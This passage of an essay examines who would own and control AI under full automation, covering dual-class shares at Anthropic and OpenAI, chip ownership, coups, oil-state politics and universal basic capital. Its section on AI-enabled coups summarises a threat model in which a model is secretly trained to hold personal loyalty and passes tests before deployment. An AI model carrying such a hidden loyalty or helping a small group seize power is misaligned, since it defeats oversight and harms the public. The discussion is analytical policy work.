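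Consumption would stay much more equal if the richest families never raised their spending, or if a tax paid for everyone else's spending. The richest families could still gain influence, because buying a newspaper or a controlling stake in an AI company is investment rather than consumption. A family could therefore come to own most of an economy while living no more lavishly than its neighbours.

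## Owning shares and controlling AI

The fourth premise of the owner-class argument is that people who own AI companies, directly or through their government, can decide what the machines are for. Small shareholders have very little such power in most large companies, and at Anthropic and OpenAI even very large shareholders have little.

### The rights that make up ownership

Somebody who owns a van can earn money with it, sell it, look under the bonnet, drive it wherever she likes or leave it in the garage. A shareholder in a delivery company has only some of these rights. She gets part of the profits if the directors pay a dividend, and she can usually sell her share when she wants. She can vote for directors and on a few large decisions, such as a merger. She can read the published accounts but not the managers' emails. She can't tell a driver where to go or order the vans off the road,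 because the law leaves those decisions to the directors and the managers they appoint.

A person who wants to live without working needs only income from shares or the right to sell them. Some shares offer just one of these for now. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, has a section titled "There Will Be No Dividends". Without dividends, an Anthropic shareholder who needed money for rent would have to sell some of her shares and lose the votes that came with them.

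To have a say over the machines, a shareholder needs the right to direct them or shut them down. Her vote is only an indirect way to get that right.

### Scattered shareholders

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described this problem in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They defined control as the power to choose a majority of a company's directors, and looked for who held it at the 200 largest American companies outside banking. At about 44 per cent of these companies, which held 58 per cent of the group's combined wealth, no shareholder owned enough to choose the board, so in effect the managers chose it. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, owned about a third of 1 per cent of the company.

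At other companies, a small group kept control through what Berle and Means called a legal device, such as selling nonvoting shares to the public. The bank Dillon, Read controlled Dodge Brothers, a carmaker worth $130 million, with voting shares worth less than $2.25 million.

Shareholders also know much less than the people who run the company. A manager works on one business, while someone with an index fund owns tiny parts of hundreds or thousands and has little reason to study any of them. Much of what determines a company's success, such as which engineers are any good, is hard to see from outside. Investors can usually stop a disaster once it becomes obvious, but they can rarely direct how the company is run. A company that ran on AI systems could be even harder to follow, since its work might happen faster than any person could read about it.

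### Votes at Anthropic and OpenAI

The leading AI developers use their share structures to separate money from control, which makes them more like Dodge Brothers than the Pennsylvania Railroad. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of share in Anthropic's October filing.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
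|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% on most matters |
| T (one share) | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects most of the directors |
| E | Employees | None | Only on certain protections |

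When Anthropic (2026) listed in November, all 980 million shares on offer were Class A. Anthropic warned in its filing that their holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that shareholders vote on.

The founders can keep their voting majority with a small stake. Together they own nearly 1.7 billion ordinary shares, or about 240 million each. This is around 10 per cent of the company, since Lichtenberg reports that half that number is about 5 per cent. They have pledged to give away four fifths of their stake, and would still cast 50.1 per cent of the votes. However, they have to act as a group. If most of them can't agree, the votes of their special share are split in the same proportions as the public's, and the share disappears if fewer than three founders are left at the company for 90 days.

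By Berle and Means's definition, the trust controls Anthropic but has no claim on its profits. The trustees' power to choose directors grew in stages (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it chose this arrangement because people with no financial interest in the company can better weigh the public's interests against the shareholders'.

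But choosing directors affects what Claude does only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the steps in between. The trust picks most of the board, the founders normally pick the rest, the board supervises the executives, and the executives and their staff decide how to train Claude and what to charge for it. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Several founders are also executives, so they help choose the board that supervises them. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

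At OpenAI, a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, has the corresponding power. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation owned 26 per cent of the business, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. Although Microsoft owned slightly more than the Foundation, it could not appoint any directors.

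The Foundation's power comes from a special class of share rather than from its 26 per cent stake. Bracy (2026), who belongs to a coalition campaigning for closer scrutiny of OpenAI, points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its whole financial stake and still choose the board. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, also by campaigners, describes slightly weaker rights, under which only the Foundation can appoint directors but others can also remove them.

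OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, which makes the public a beneficiary of sorts. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, about 0.025 per cent of the value of those holdings. Members of the public can't sell their part of this wealth, vote on it or demand an income from it.

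Formal control can also fail when somebody tries to use it. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it had the right to do. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The Foundation's oversight today may be similarly weak in practice. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the Foundation and the business had almost identical boards, and that the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman.

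Other developers have more ordinary forms of founder control. Meta's 2025 proxy statement (a document for shareholders before their annual vote) shows that Mark Zuckerberg held about 61 per cent of the votes, though he owned only around 13 per cent of the company. Google's founders have also long held extra votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years.

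Investors haven't obviously lost money by giving up votes. Ritter found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders with good prospects may find it easier to insist on keeping control, so the figures don't show that giving up votes makes shareholders richer.

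One vote per share would not give ordinary people much control either, since the wealthiest tenth of American households own nearly all public shares. A trust whose trustees take their duties seriously could serve people without shares better than shareholder democracy would, but those people could not replace trustees who neglected their duties.

### Who owns the chips

An AI company's model is a file that does nothing until somebody runs it on a very large number of chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, from a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google was the largest owner. It held around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

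The companies that train the leading AI models often rent their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. It estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. The estimates were 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceX's AI division. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and DeepMind may have been using more than OpenAI.

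These five developers together used about 6.1 million units. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that all the AI compute then in operation came to about 16 million units, so the five used a little under two fifths of it. Much of the rest went to other work, such as choosing advertisements or running smaller companies' software.

Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that carry almost no votes, but they own most of the machines on which Claude runs. Neither could easily switch Claude off, since doing so would presumably break a contract and lose a huge customer. They have more influence when a lease comes up for renewal, because a customer this large can't move quickly. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing included $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure.

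Anthropic is reducing its dependence on any one supplier and now also rents from SpaceX, a competitor. Even ownership of the machines can be divided. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that outside investors own parts of some data centres and that lenders have a claim on others if the borrower stops paying. A person could own part of a data centre through her pension fund without knowing which company's AI runs in it.

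### What the developers know

A developer can learn what a new model can do months before anyone else. During that time, it can use the model in its own research, decide which officials to tell, and plan its spending around abilities its competitors haven't heard of. Shareholders and legislators have to base their decisions on the models they know about.

Leading developers hold stronger models than the ones they sell. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

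Developers usually explain such delays by saying they need time to test a model and build safeguards against misuse. That is a good reason here, because a criminal with the same methods could attack systems before their owners had replaced the weak algorithms. But the delay still left two companies to decide who should know, and an ordinary shareholder in Anthropic found out at the same time as the public.

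Outside inspectors only partly solve this. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, access to internal data on how fast its models were improving. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

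METR's conclusion is much more credible than Anthropic's word alone, since METR saw the evidence and was willing to criticise Anthropic's earlier report for understating the acceleration. Outside readers still can't check it. Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is plausible, but it would apply to almost any important discovery about making AI better, and it would be strongest for the facts that matter most to the balance of power between developers.

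### Seizing power with loyal AI

Control could become far more concentrated than any share structure allows. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy.

The argument starts from the fact that nobody can seize or hold a state alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. If AI systems could do all this work and obeyed one leader, that leader would no longer need people who might refuse.

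Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of government or a general could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone at an AI developer could secretly train a model to have such a personal loyalty, and the model would behave normally in tests before being deployed in armies and ministries. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use their advantage in areas like strategy, persuasion and hacking until nobody could stop them.

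Seizing power with AI does not require owning it. An executive with 2 per cent of the shares, or an official with none, could do it if he had access to the systems and could avoid the people meant to watch him. Shareholders would then keep only the property rights that the new rulers chose to allow.

The argument is a forecast, because it depends on AI that can replace nearly everyone whose cooperation a coup needs, and current systems can't do that. It also depends on one group getting well ahead. Several developers now have comparable models and compute, which makes exclusive access hard to keep. AI-assisted research might change that. If one developer started with a lead worth six months of progress and then moved twice as fast as its nearest rival, its lead after a year would be worth eighteen months at the rival's pace. If both sped up equally, the lead wouldn't grow in this way.

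Secret loyalties are harder to assess because a well-hidden one would leave little evidence. The paper recommends that outsiders audit models for them, that developers share their strongest systems with several independent parties, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. It also recommends firm rules about what AI systems may do for the people in charge. Each measure limits the right to direct AI systems, regardless of who owns them.

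### A sliver of half an AI company

Suppose the US government acquired half of an AI company and divided the shares equally among all American adults. If the company were worth $1.3 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, each of about 270 million adults would get shares worth roughly $2,400. A 4 per cent return would give each of them $96 a year. If the company became a hundred times as valuable, that income would be $9,600, which would help a lot but wouldn't be enough to live on in most of the country.

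With one vote per share, she would have about one in 540 million of the votes. If careful voting by shareholders raised the company's value by 1 per cent, or $13 billion, she would gain $24. She would gain the same $24 if other shareholders did the reading and she didn't vote, so it would be sensible for her to ignore the ballot paper.

If many citizens reasoned this way, they would have much less than half the influence. If three in ten citizens voted and nine tenths of the other shares were voted, citizens would cast only a quarter of the votes. Under share classes like Anthropic's, citizens would lose to the founders' single share even if every adult in the country voted the same way.

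She would have no more information than any other small investor, and no right to direct the machines or turn them off. If she also couldn't sell her small stake, she would have only the income. She would be in almost the same position if she owned no shares and the government taxed away half of the company's payouts and divided the money equally.

Everyone's small stakes would still add up to a very large one. If a single body, such as a public fund, voted on everyone's behalf, it could often choose the board of a company with ordinary shares. But then the people who ran that body would hold the power. If they answered to a president, public ownership could give one politician control of a leading AI developer, a situation Davidson and his co-authors worry about.

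### Regulation, pooled votes and open models

Citizens can constrain a company without owning it, since states regulate firms in which they have no shares. For example, when OpenAI reorganised, it agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that directors would consider only its mission, and not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. A committee of OpenAI's charity can halt the release of a model. OpenAI must also give the state 21 days' notice before the charity consents to a change of control, and pay for any experts the Attorney General wants to help review it.

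That is far more than a small shareholder could get, and Californians obtained it through an elected official. However, California had unusually strong power over OpenAI because the state supervises charities and OpenAI grew out of one, whereas most developers have never been charities. The Attorney General also recorded that he was relying solely on information and assurances from OpenAI, so the agreement is only as reliable as what the company tells him. He can ask for more information, and Bracy reports that the Attorney General's office has since confirmed an ongoing investigation.

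The industry's physical size also helps regulators. A government could stop a model from running without understanding it, if the data centres were on its territory and it was willing to give orders to the few companies that own most of the chips. This works much less well for a country whose citizens use AI that runs abroad.

Small shareholders can also pool their votes, and already do to some extent through pension and index funds. A fund manager with 5 per cent of a company gets a meeting with the directors, unlike someone with ten shares. Pooling works best at companies with scattered shareholders and ordinary voting rights, and can do very little where founders have a fixed majority. Lichtenberg notes that big investors have opposed multiple share classes for years but keep buying because they want to own these companies. At Anthropic, a united public vote would matter mainly if the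 founders fell out.

Open-weight models give people some control over AI without shareholder votes. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, modify it and keep it. This makes it harder for a small group to keep an ability to itself, and users who dislike one company's rules can go elsewhere. But the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading models, and they still need chips to run. A university with 2,000 H100s could run the same model as OpenAI and still have only about 1/900 of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Publishing a model also makes misuse harder to stop, because the developer, its shareholders and governments can't reliably shut down or take back copies that other people hold.

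## Would people who are no longer needed keep their claims?

The fifth premise of the owner-class argument is that people would keep their property and benefits even after governments stopped needing their work. A share or a pension is worth something only while courts, officials and, as a last resort, the police enforce it. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, observes that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or a company, and that private property depends on power.

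### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that people who are no longer needed would not keep their claims by default. In their account, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can affect who holds power. A government that taxes wages gains from good schools, fair courts and a safety net that lets people risk starting a business. Technology companies offer engineers free meals and laundry because the engineers could otherwise leave for a competitor.

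Once AI does the work, better schools no longer raise tax revenue, and companies no longer need to please anyone. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. A common reply is that parents will always want human teachers, but Drago and Laine answer that this preference doesn't give anyone a reason to fund the school.

They also suggest that a government's sources of revenue can serve as a warning sign. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied on average 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. The United States gets about 7 per cent of its federal revenue from corporate tax, so it is still far from depending on its AI companies for revenue.

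*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to soldiers and officials, who could no longer check a ruler by refusing orders if AI replaced them. It also warns that state payments could make the problem worse, because citizens would depend on the government for their income while the government no longer needed their taxes. The government could then cut off a protester's income by stopping her payments, which is harder to do when she works for a private company.

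There is good evidence that the need for soldiers has affected taxes. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared 20 countries over two centuries. They found that governments that raised mass armies, above all in the First World War, increased taxes on the rich far more than those that didn't, and that extending the vote had little effect by itself. Britain stopped conscripting people in 1960 and the United States in 1973, but both went on to spend more on welfare. People kept their benefits after they were no longer needed as conscripts, though they were still needed as workers.

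The history of schooling fits the theory less well. *Gradual Disempowerment* attributes public education partly to states' need for skilled workers. Agustina Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schools after internal conflict, hoping to make people more obedient. Chile did this in the rebel provinces after its 1859 civil war. A government with that motive could want schools even if it didn't need skilled workers, though people might not choose that kind of school for themselves.

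Drago and Laine expect competition between countries to push down payments to citizens too, since a state that taxed AI companies to support its citizens could fall behind one that didn't. How far behind depends on where the money comes from. Suppose one country invests 40 per cent of its output and grows by 10 per cent a year. Its rival pays 13 per cent of output to citizens, roughly the cost of the $150,000 payment described earlier. If the rival funds this entirely by investing less, it grows by 6.75 per cent a year, and after 20 years its economy is a little over half the size of the first country's. If it instead taxes money that owners would have spent on themselves, it loses no growth.

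The burden also shrinks over time if the payment rises only with inflation. By the end of those 20 years, it would take less than 4 per cent of the rival's output. So competition might stop payments from growing with the economy, but it is a weak reason to expect a rich country to let its people starve.

### The vote as a concession

The theory of democracy behind this worry comes largely from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they argue that nineteenth-century elites feared revolution and gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them, because no other promise of redistribution would have been believed. A ruler facing an angry crowd can offer cheap bread, but everyone knows he can withdraw it once the crowd has gone home.

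Suppose a revolution would be worth 20 a year to each worker, and the elite can give each worker up to 50 in any year when workers are strong enough to revolt. If workers are that strong every other year, they can expect an average of 25 a year, so they have no reason to rebel and the elite keeps power. If they are that strong only one year in ten, they can expect an average of only 5, so they will revolt while they can unless the elite offers them something lasting, such as the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why Germany, whose socialist movement was a constant threat, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

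*Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Robinson and Acemoglu 2005) also considers the cost of repression. If crushing a revolt would destroy 30 per cent of the elite's income and voters would tax away only 20 per cent, the elite accepts democracy. If AI police cut the cost of repression to 5 per cent, the elite crushes the revolt. However, automation would also make it very cheap to keep everyone comfortable, so an elite might pay people generously while keeping political power for itself. The theory implies that nobody should trust such an arrangement.

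In this theory, workers get the vote because they are dangerous, and their usefulness matters only as far as it makes them dangerous. Trammell and Patel describe how later writers connect the two by arguing that industrial work brought people together in large numbers, where they could organise, and gave them the power to stop production. By this argument, if AI takes away that economic power, workers will lose their political power too. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats a breakdown of democratic institutions as an unlikely but very bad outcome, whereas Drago and Laine think something like it would happen by default.

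People in today's democracies already have the vote, so somebody would have to take it away or make it meaningless. Coups have done this in many Latin American democracies, as Acemoglu and Robinson note in *Our Argument* (2006). But conflict between rich and poor explains only some changes of regime. Haggard and Kaufman's *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012) found such conflict in just over half of the moves to democracy between 1980 and 2000, and in less than a third of the moves away from it. Losing the power to strike would therefore remove one important support for democracy, but perhaps not the only one.

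### What oil money does to governments

Countries whose governments rely on oil revenue come closest to the situation Drago and Laine describe, because that revenue depends very little on what most citizens do. Economists and political scientists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of such countries to have slower growth, more poverty or less democracy than others.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is far from true of Oman. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand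 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) attributes the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. Oman's rulers faced a serious rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar in the 1960s and 1970s, and they used schools, clinics and public jobs to win people over. Across a larger set of countries, the paper finds that threats to take over the central government led to better welfare in states with oil, but not in states without it. Omanis didn't need to be productive to get a share of the oil money, but it helped a great deal that some of them had been willing to fight.

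The evidence on democracy is more disputed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that reliance on oil exports predicted a lower democracy score five years later, after allowing for income and several other differences. The pattern was not limited to the Middle East. Oil dependence at the level of Nigeria or Kuwait predicted a score about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale.

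Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) object in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that this kind of comparison can confuse cause and effect. A badly governed country may depend on oil because the rest of its economy is weak, and it might have been a dictatorship even without oil. They collected data on 168 countries, in some cases going back to 1800, and tested whether each country became less democratic as its own reliance on resources grew. They also compared resource-rich countries with neighbours that had few resources. They found no resource curse, and many of their tests pointed to a small benefit for democracy.

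Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) went back to the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry and collected the profits themselves. Andersen and Ross found that oil did make autocracies less likely to become democratic, but only after this change, so averaging over two centuries had hidden the effect.

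Studying oil discoveries is another way to separate cause from effect, since geology has little to do with politics. In *More Oil, Less Democracy*, Kevin Tsui (2011) estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq started with, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after 30 years. The estimate is less precise when he measures oil per person.

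I think Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument, and their result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants governments to live on taxes from a few AI companies. But the studies mostly show that oil money keeps autocrats in power, not that it brings down working democracies. Drago and Laine themselves cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the usual example of the latter.

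The comparison with oil could also be too optimistic. Oil runs out, so a ruler has some reason to prepare his people for other work, and he needs human soldiers in the meantime. A government with advanced AI and robots would have no such reason to prepare its people and would not need human soldiers. And fewer than one person in seven lives in a liberal democracy, according to the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems.

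### Welfare spending and the influence of the rich

Barnett and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the past century, in which rich countries have spent a growing share of income on people who don't work. They argue that the wealthy would have abolished progressive taxes and most welfare programmes long ago if they had been able to.

This shows that the rich don't get everything they want, but not that they would lose the same fight after full automation. They have had their own reasons to put up with the welfare state, including healthy workers and social peace. The spending also has explanations other than growing wealth. In *Growing Public* (2004), Peter Lindert attributes much of the increase to the spread of voting and to ageing populations. If voting caused much of the increase, the trend should continue only while votes still influence policy.

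Drago and Laine cite Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler*, which attributes every large fall in inequality to mass warfare, revolution, state collapse or plague. That is a reason to doubt that voters would ever equalise wealth, but less reason to doubt that they would pay for everyone's food and housing, because welfare states have grown in peacetime and alongside very unequal wealth.

The best-known study of who influences American policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics*, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014). They checked whether the government adopted the policies proposed in 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 within four years of each survey. They estimated the separate influence of middle-income people, the affluent (those at the 90th percentile of income) and interest groups. The government adopted about 45 per cent of the changes that four in five affluent people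 favoured, and 18 per cent of those that only one in five favoured. Middle-income people's views made almost no difference once the study accounted for the views of the other groups.

The middle and the affluent usually want the same things, which weakens this result. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The affluent got their way on 53 per cent of those and the middle on 47 per cent, a gap small enough to be chance. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) adds that the original method tends to underestimate the influence of the middle, and that the model explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in what the government did.

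The study doesn't refute Barnett and colleagues, but it gives them little support. Its affluent group starts at a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 prices. Most people at that level live on their salaries, and the surveys can't measure the influence of a few billionaires, let alone of someone who owned a large part of an automated economy. Barnett and colleagues rely on research showing that campaign spending has small effects on votes, but rich people can also buy newspapers and hire lobbyists. Mowshowitz quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires didn't turn their wealth into political power but now says he can't claim this of all of them.

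If voters did keep control, there are reasons to expect more redistribution. Trammell and Patel point out that governments would no longer have to encourage hard work by letting people keep a large share of what they earn, and that people consider inherited wealth less fair than high pay. Mowshowitz expects massive redistribution if democratic control lasts, although he thinks public support for a generous welfare state is shrinking.

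Job losses do not always increase support for redistribution. David Autor and colleagues (2020) found in *Importing Political Polarization?* that competition from Chinese imports helped conservative Republicans in mostly white American districts. *What is Work For?* (2026) explains that standard theory predicts the opposite, with people who lose their jobs supporting higher public spending and parties of the left. Full automation might make redistribution more popular because it would affect nearly everyone, but the first waves of job losses might not have that effect.

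### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel accept that democracy might not survive full automation by default, but they think people could preserve it. They suggest that people can have power because they are needed for production or because they can destroy things, and that the second kind of power could stay widespread after the first had gone. Their example is a disgruntled worker who threatens to release an engineered virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year, though they don't recommend this. They want people to have enough power to demand a say without being able to wreck the world, and they compare the task to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit.

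Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe a scheme in which each citizen would own some valuable equipment with a "kill switch" that lets her redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. People could then switch off capital much as strikers withdraw their labour. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea might sound cartoonish and that it would carry immense risks if done badly.

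One risk is that a single person may be able to use a switch alone, whereas a strike needs many people. If each of 270 million American adults could cause a serious disaster, and one in a million did so each year, there would be 270 a year. A safer design might stop the machines only when, say, a tenth of all citizens pressed their switches together. That would be much more like a general strike, and similarly difficult to organise.

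Mowshowitz reports Kulveit's objection that ordinary people's share of the useful capacity for violence would fall towards zero along with their share of capital, so their threats would stop working. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, this could happen because a government with good enough AI could predict unrest and stop it before it spread. Mowshowitz adds that once voters no longer provide economic or military strength, the people who have it will decide what happens.

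The kill switches are also vulnerable to the problem they are meant to solve, because somebody has to install them and whoever controls the machines has to leave them connected. People would have the best chance of getting them while they could still strike, but that is also when they would feel the least need for them.

Oman's history partly supports Trammell and Patel, because a rebellion there got ordinary people a share of wealth they had done little to produce. But the sultan had to fight the rebels with human soldiers, many of them foreign, and the war took years. A ruler with a robotic army might have found it cheaper to win the war without providing clinics. The capacity to disrupt is a source of power, but most people would keep that capacity after full automation only if they had deliberately built it into the system beforehand.

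### Are pensioners a good test?

Trammell and Ho also think the pessimists may be too fatalistic, since nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose work it doesn't need, especially the elderly. Such an arrangement can last, they explain, because a rich citizen who stops paying tax faces courts and police that other rich citizens' taxes pay for, so nobody gains by cheating alone. A shock could still upset this balance, and the wealthy might agree to change the rules.

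Pensioners do well partly because they vote. In the 2024 US election, about 75 per cent of citizens aged 65 or over voted, compared with 48 per cent of those aged 18 to 24, according to the Census Bureau. British policy in the 2010s shows roughly how much this can matter. Between 2015 and 2019 the basic state pension rose from £115.95 to £129.20 a week, under a rule that protected it against both inflation and rising wages. Meanwhile, the government held the main unemployment benefit for adults at £73.10. This cut the real incomes of unemployed people, who might have gone back to work, while protecting pensioners, most of whom never would. A government interested only in productive workers should have done the opposite.

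So votes can protect people who don't work, at least in a country where other people do. But pensioners have other advantages. Most of them worked for decades, and voters think they have earned their pensions. Workers also have a selfish reason to keep the system going, because they expect to grow old and many would have to support their own parents if it stopped. The owner of a robot factory can't expect to lose their capital in the way that workers expect to grow old. And today's pensioners live among a majority whose labour, taxes and military service the government still needs.

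People with severe disabilities from birth are a harder test, because many have never worked and never will. Democracies support them too, though often less generously than pensioners. This support is some of the best evidence for the fifth premise, because it's hard to explain by what the recipients produce or any threat they could pose.

Under a dictatorship, similar people have had no such protection. In 1940 and 1941 Nazi Germany killed about 70,000 patients from psychiatric and other institutions in the T4 programme, for which doctors had to report how much work each patient could do. Hitler halted the gassings in August 1941, and many historians think protests by relatives and churches were part of the reason, but the killing continued less openly. The regime was at war and needed those relatives as workers and soldiers, whereas a government wouldn't need them after full automation.

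## Ways to make everyone an owner of AI

Most households own too little to live on, and families without wages could easily lose what they have. So a government that wanted everyone to have a lasting claim on AI's profits would have to create that claim. Politicians and AI companies proposed several ways to do this in 2026. The proposals differ in how much they would pay, who would control the companies, and how easily a later government could stop the payments.

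### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a country wants its citizens to get half the profits of a company that makes robots. It could put half of the company's shares in a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, and pay the returns to citizens. It could put the shares in personal accounts and let people sell them, or give people personal shares that they can't sell. Or it could leave the shares with their current owners, tax the profits at 50 per cent and pay everyone a guaranteed income.

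| | Who gets the income | Who votes | Can the holder sell it? | How the claim could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State fund | Whoever the law names | The fund's managers | No | The legislature stops the payments or spends the fund |
| Personal account | The account holder | The holder, or a fund manager for her | Yes | She sells, or the state confiscates it |
| Unsellable personal share | The holder, usually for life | The holder, or a fund she chooses | No | The state abolishes the shares |
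| Guaranteed income | Whoever the law names | The private owners | No | The legislature cuts it |

If the company makes a profit of 1,000 and pays it all out, citizens get 500 in every case. The claims differ when something goes wrong. A woman who needs an expensive operation can sell the shares in her account, but then she loses the income from them. With any of the other claims, she keeps the income but may not be able to pay for the operation. A legislature can cut a guaranteed income or a fund's dividend in an ordinary budget. To end the personal claims, it would have to take property from millions of named people, who would probably resist more.

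### Meade and Rawls

The economist James Meade compared several of these arrangements in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), partly because automation worried him. He imagined a country where machines had pushed down wages and a few immensely rich owners employed other people as servants. One remedy was a welfare state that taxed the rich and topped up low incomes. Another was a "property-owning democracy", which would spread private property across the population, for example by taxing large inheritances more heavily. The state could also own capital and pay everyone a social dividend. Meade thought a country might need a mixture.

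The philosopher John Rawls took up Meade's term for a more political purpose. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he objects that even a generous welfare state can leave nearly all productive property with a small class, which then has too much influence over politics. A property-owning democracy would spread wealth and skills widely from the start, so there would be less need to top up incomes afterwards.

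Rawls's argument favours shares over a guaranteed income, even if both pay the same. But it only partly supports a state fund, which moves power from a few owners to a few officials. Rawls's remedy relied on education as well as property, and under full automation skills would no longer earn anyone a living, so the remedy would depend on property alone.

### Shares that nobody can sell

The economist John Roemer worked out a version of the unsellable share in *A Future for Socialism* (1994). All adults would receive the same number of coupons and exchange them for shares in mutual funds, which would use the coupons to buy shares in companies. People would get dividends in ordinary money. They could move their coupons from a fund that held chip makers to one that held robot makers, but they could never turn them into cash, and when they died the coupons would go back to the state. Share prices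 in coupons would still rise and fall, reflecting which companies investors expected to do well.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) note that Roemer's plan resembles today's proposals for universal basic capital, which would give every person an asset that yields income. They argue that people must not be able to transfer these assets, or the effect on inequality would collapse. Even if only one in fifty remaining holders sold up each year because of debt or illness, half would have sold their assets after about 35 years, mostly to people who were already rich.

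A ban on sales also has drawbacks. People who urgently needed money couldn't sell their largest asset, and some would look for ways around the ban, such as signing over the next twenty years of dividends to a lender. Courts would have to refuse to enforce such contracts.

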